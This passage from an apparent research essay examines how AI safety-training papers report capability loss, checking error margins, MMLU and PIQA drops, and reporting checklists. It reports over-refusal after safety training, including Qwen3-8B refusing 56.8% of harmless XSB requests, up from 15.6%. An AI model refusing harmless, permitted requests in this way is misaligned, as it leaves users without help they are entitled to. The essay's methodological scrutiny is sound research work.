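A larger problem is that the utility tests gave the model questions as plain text, without the chat template or the system prompt that asks for a decision, both of which it would have in practice. In the paper's table, the untrained models' utility scores are identical to the second decimal with and without the new system prompt, because the tests didn't use it. The paper describes this type of scoring as "largely insensitive to safety training". The scores are therefore good evidence that the weights still contain the knowledge, but they don't show how often a user would get a correct answer.

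The drawbacks of the training are easier to see in the conversation tests. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original Llama model refused 10.0% of them. It refused 20.4% after training with the self-verified reward and 21.6% after training with the external one. On XSB, a similar test, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8% with the self-verified reward. Ma and colleagues call the extra refusals "a real cost rather than noise", although their abstract describes the loss of helpfulness as modest.

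The external-reward Llama model also did worse on MT-Bench, where its average grade fell from 6.20 to 5.21. Combining the two published intervals gives a margin of error of 0.57 on the drop. The paper computes each interval from 160 grades, consistent with two replies in each of 80 conversations, and treats the grades as independent. If both replies in a conversation always got the same grade, the margin would grow to 0.80, still less than the drop of 0.99. The system prompt had already lowered the grade to 5.81 before any training, so training accounts for about 0.6 of the drop. On Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench grades went up, mostly because of the same prompt.

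### A loss described as marginal

Tice and colleagues generated millions of documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations and made these about 1% of the pretraining text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. On questions that offer one acceptable and one harmful action, the model chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them.

They also added similar documents later, either during the last tenth of training or during a short extra stage at the end. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. The resulting capability scores, in percent, are:

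| Benchmark | No added documents | Added throughout | Added in last tenth | Added in extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| **Average** | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Two models' MMLU scores fell from 53% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that scores "remain largely consistent". If the researchers used the full test, the unpaired margin of error on each drop is about 1.2 points. The published scores are whole numbers, so rounding could put each drop off by up to another point. Even after subtracting both from the six-point drop, the loss is at least 3.8 points.

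The model that saw the documents throughout training scored 11 points lower than the original model on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing would give about 50%. The original model scored 16 points above guessing and the new one only 5, so the new model had lost about two-thirds of the original's measurable ability on this test.

Rounding also makes the average drop look slightly smaller. The printed averages, 49 and 45, differ by 4 points, but the drop calculated from the seven columns is 4.6. The choice of questions adds an uncertainty of roughly 1.2 points either way, so the interval is about 3.4 to 5.8. The other two models drop by close to 2 points on average, with intervals of about 1 to 3. All three checkpoints therefore appear to have lost some capability.

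Whether the method caused all of this is less certain, because each version had only one training run. Tice and colleagues suggest that a different order of training data may have contributed to the changes in the model that saw the documents throughout training. The two later versions started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the original, which removes much of the randomness, and both fell to 47% on MMLU. Chance in training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole six-point drop, but it could more easily explain the two-point drop in the average.

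The main capability table leaves out a useful control, the model trained on a similar number of documents about badly behaved AI systems. If that model's scores had dropped as much, the cause would probably be synthetic text in general, not its subject.

The capability tests also had a narrower purpose, which was to check that the models weren't choosing fewer harmful actions simply because they were less capable. An average loss of 4.6 points would hardly explain a fall from 45% to 9%, so the scores are good enough for that purpose. They are weak evidence that developers can adopt the method with only a "marginal" loss in capability, because they show a loss and the paper doesn't specify how large a loss would still be marginal.

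### A gain described as virtually no cost

*QA-LIGN* reports no benchmark drop. Dineen and colleagues had a language model turn three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions. During training, a judge model uses these questions to score a first draft and a revision of each answer, and the model being trained gets a bonus if the revision improves on the draft. After 100 training steps, attacks succeeded on 18.7% of prompts across six safety tests, compared with 34.9% for a model trained with DPO for the same number of steps.

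Accuracy on GSM8K rose by "4.09%". This probably means percentage points rather than a relative increase, because 54 of the 1,319 questions is 4.09%. The text doesn't give the two accuracies, but the unpaired margin is at most about 3.8 points whatever they are. At its widest, the interval for the gain is therefore 0.3 to 7.9 points, which is fairly strong evidence that this checkpoint got better at GSM8K. For the other two benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, the text reports only "comparable gains".

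This result is difficult to apply elsewhere because *QA-LIGN* started from a version of Llama-3.1 8B that had been fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. That fine-tuning may have made the model worse at math, in which case almost any further training on good answers could repair some of the damage. A model trained with DPO for 800 steps scored within 0.15 points (two questions) of the *QA-LIGN* model, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the new method. A developer who starts from Meta's official model would need to measure the drop from that model.

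The paper's claim of "virtually no cost" also doesn't account for longer answers. The trained model writes a draft, a critique and then a revision. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts writing two answers instead of one as a 100% tax, and by that measure the extra text would be a heavy tax on a commercial product. The extra text could also have raised the model's GSM8K score, if the model used its revision as a second attempt at the problem.

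Dineen and colleagues report uncertainty for their safety scores. The "±" in those tables comes from three sets of answers by the same checkpoint, so it includes generation noise but not variance between training seeds. They also ran a significance test on refusals of harmless requests, where their model refused 0.67% of 200 prompts and the shorter DPO run refused 4.8% (p = 0.006). A count of papers with statistical tests would include this one, although the text gives neither a test nor an interval for the claim that the model kept its capabilities.

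### When the method is designed to prevent the loss

Sun and colleagues try to avoid a capability loss by changing how the model learns. Each step of training moves the model's weights in the direction that most quickly improves its safety, and this direction can also affect other abilities. Their method uses small sets of general examples to work out which directions matter for those abilities. It then removes that part of every safety update. In symbols, if $g$ is the safety direction and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit directions that span the protected ones, the training step follows

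$$g - U(U^\top g).$$

This leaves the model's error on the general examples unchanged if the step is small enough. But real training takes many steps of finite size, and the important directions shift as the weights change, so the method has to recalculate them from time to time. Sun and colleagues say they offer no overall guarantee. The design gives reason to expect a smaller loss, but putting an upper limit on that loss requires an evaluation.

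The choice of general examples could also bias such an evaluation. The method is meant to protect abilities including truthfulness and helpfulness, and the paper groups most of its capability benchmarks under those two headings. Abilities that the examples don't cover may decline more than the benchmarks suggest. Testing those abilities might reveal this, but adding questions from the same benchmarks wouldn't.

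The paper's main result is an average performance gain. After fine-tuning followed by DPO, a Qwen model gained 33.98% with standard training and 42.74% with the new method, while a Llama model gained 19.74% and 32.98%, respectively. Gains this large presumably come mainly from the safety tests, so the average could rise even if the MMLU score fell. A one-point drop in MMLU would be easy to miss because it is smaller than the margin of about 1.7 points estimated earlier for the paper's MMLU scores.

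### Reasons for not repeating the training

Tice and colleagues explain that pretraining is too expensive to repeat with different seeds. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip. This is a good reason not to repeat the training run for the model that saw the new documents throughout training.

The computing required is a weaker reason not to repeat training for the version with the short extra stage. That stage used 1 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original training, and would take about 36 hours on one chip at the same computing time per token. The fine-tuning that followed used another 4 billion tokens. Repeating both stages would need about 1% of the original computing, plus whatever preference training requires. Several repeats would show how much the average drop of about 2 points varies between runs that start from the same pretrained model.

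The paper also cites research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds. That research is useful if it gives a figure for seed variation that readers can add to the interval. The paper averages its misalignment scores over eight prompt formats, but the same checkpoint answered all of them, so differences between formats show how scores vary with the prompt rather than with the seed.

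Ma et al. and Dineen et al. both used the LM Evaluation Harness, so they could have computed a paired interval over questions with very little work and no additional training. High training costs therefore don't explain why a paper leaves out such an interval.

Safety gains are often too large to be noise, but that doesn't show whether the capability loss is real. In *ShallowDefend*, the external reward raised the Llama model's safe replies by 33.0 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The average utility drop was 0.56 points, with a margin of 1.5. The safety gain is clear even without a precise interval, but the utility drop could be zero or close to 2 points.

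A large safety gain can justify accepting a larger loss, if the evidence shows that the loss is no larger than what was accepted. Suppose a developer would accept an average loss of up to 5 points for the safety gain in *Alignment Pretraining*. The two versions that added documents late would pass, but the version that added them throughout would not, because the upper limit of its estimated loss is about 5.6 points before accounting for variation between seeds.

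A large safety gain can also be a reason to look harder for side effects, because a method that greatly changes when a model refuses is likely to change some answers to harmless requests too. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Llama, the four trained models with safe-reply rates between 60% and 70% refused 8% to 12% of the harmless XSTest requests, while the three with rates above 86% refused 17% to 22%. The pattern is less regular for Qwen3-8B, where the model with the most refusals was not the safest.

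### What conference checklists ask for

Many machine-learning conferences ask authors to fill in a checklist about their experiments. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reproduces the question about whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. The same guidelines appear in *ThinkSafe* (2026) and *SAVeR²*, which both propose safety training for reasoning models.

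The guidelines ask authors to:

- state what the error bars cover, such as different starting weights or different samples of data
- explain how they calculated the error bars and what they assumed
- say whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error
- avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as a negative error rate

If safety papers followed the first of these rules, readers could see at once whether a "±" reflects variation across training runs or only across repeated answers from the same model.

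However, authors may answer "yes" if they give error bars "at least for the experiments that support the main claims". A team could decide that its main claim is about safety and report utility scores without error bars. This would be hard to defend in the three safety-method papers in the table above, because preserved capabilities or a small loss of capability is clearly one of the main claims in each, mentioned in the abstract or the conclusion.

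A paper can also follow every guideline without showing whether a small drop exceeds evaluation noise. In the invented example, the paper could satisfy the checklist by printing a standard error of 0.4 points beside each score and explaining that it comes from the choice of questions. A reader could then work out only the unpaired interval and would know nothing about results from other seeds. The guidelines don't call for churn, per-question results or a margin, all of which matter more for a claim of no loss than for a claim of improvement.

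Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes checking answer-extraction programs for accuracy and bias, and measuring how much a required answer format affects scores. A safety team could apply both checks to the model before and after training.

Checklists seem to work best when reviewers can easily verify the answer. A reviewer can see in seconds whether a paper has a limitations section, but has to read the methods closely to tell whether an error bar accounts for variation between training seeds. De Wynter found that the share of state-of-the-art papers with a limitations section stayed steady, and credits the rule at ACL, a major language-technology conference, that every paper must have one. The share with statistical tests fell between 2023 and 2024. De Wynter also cites a study which found that 66 papers from leading conferences followed only 15% to 35% of recommended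 evaluation practices, and only in part.
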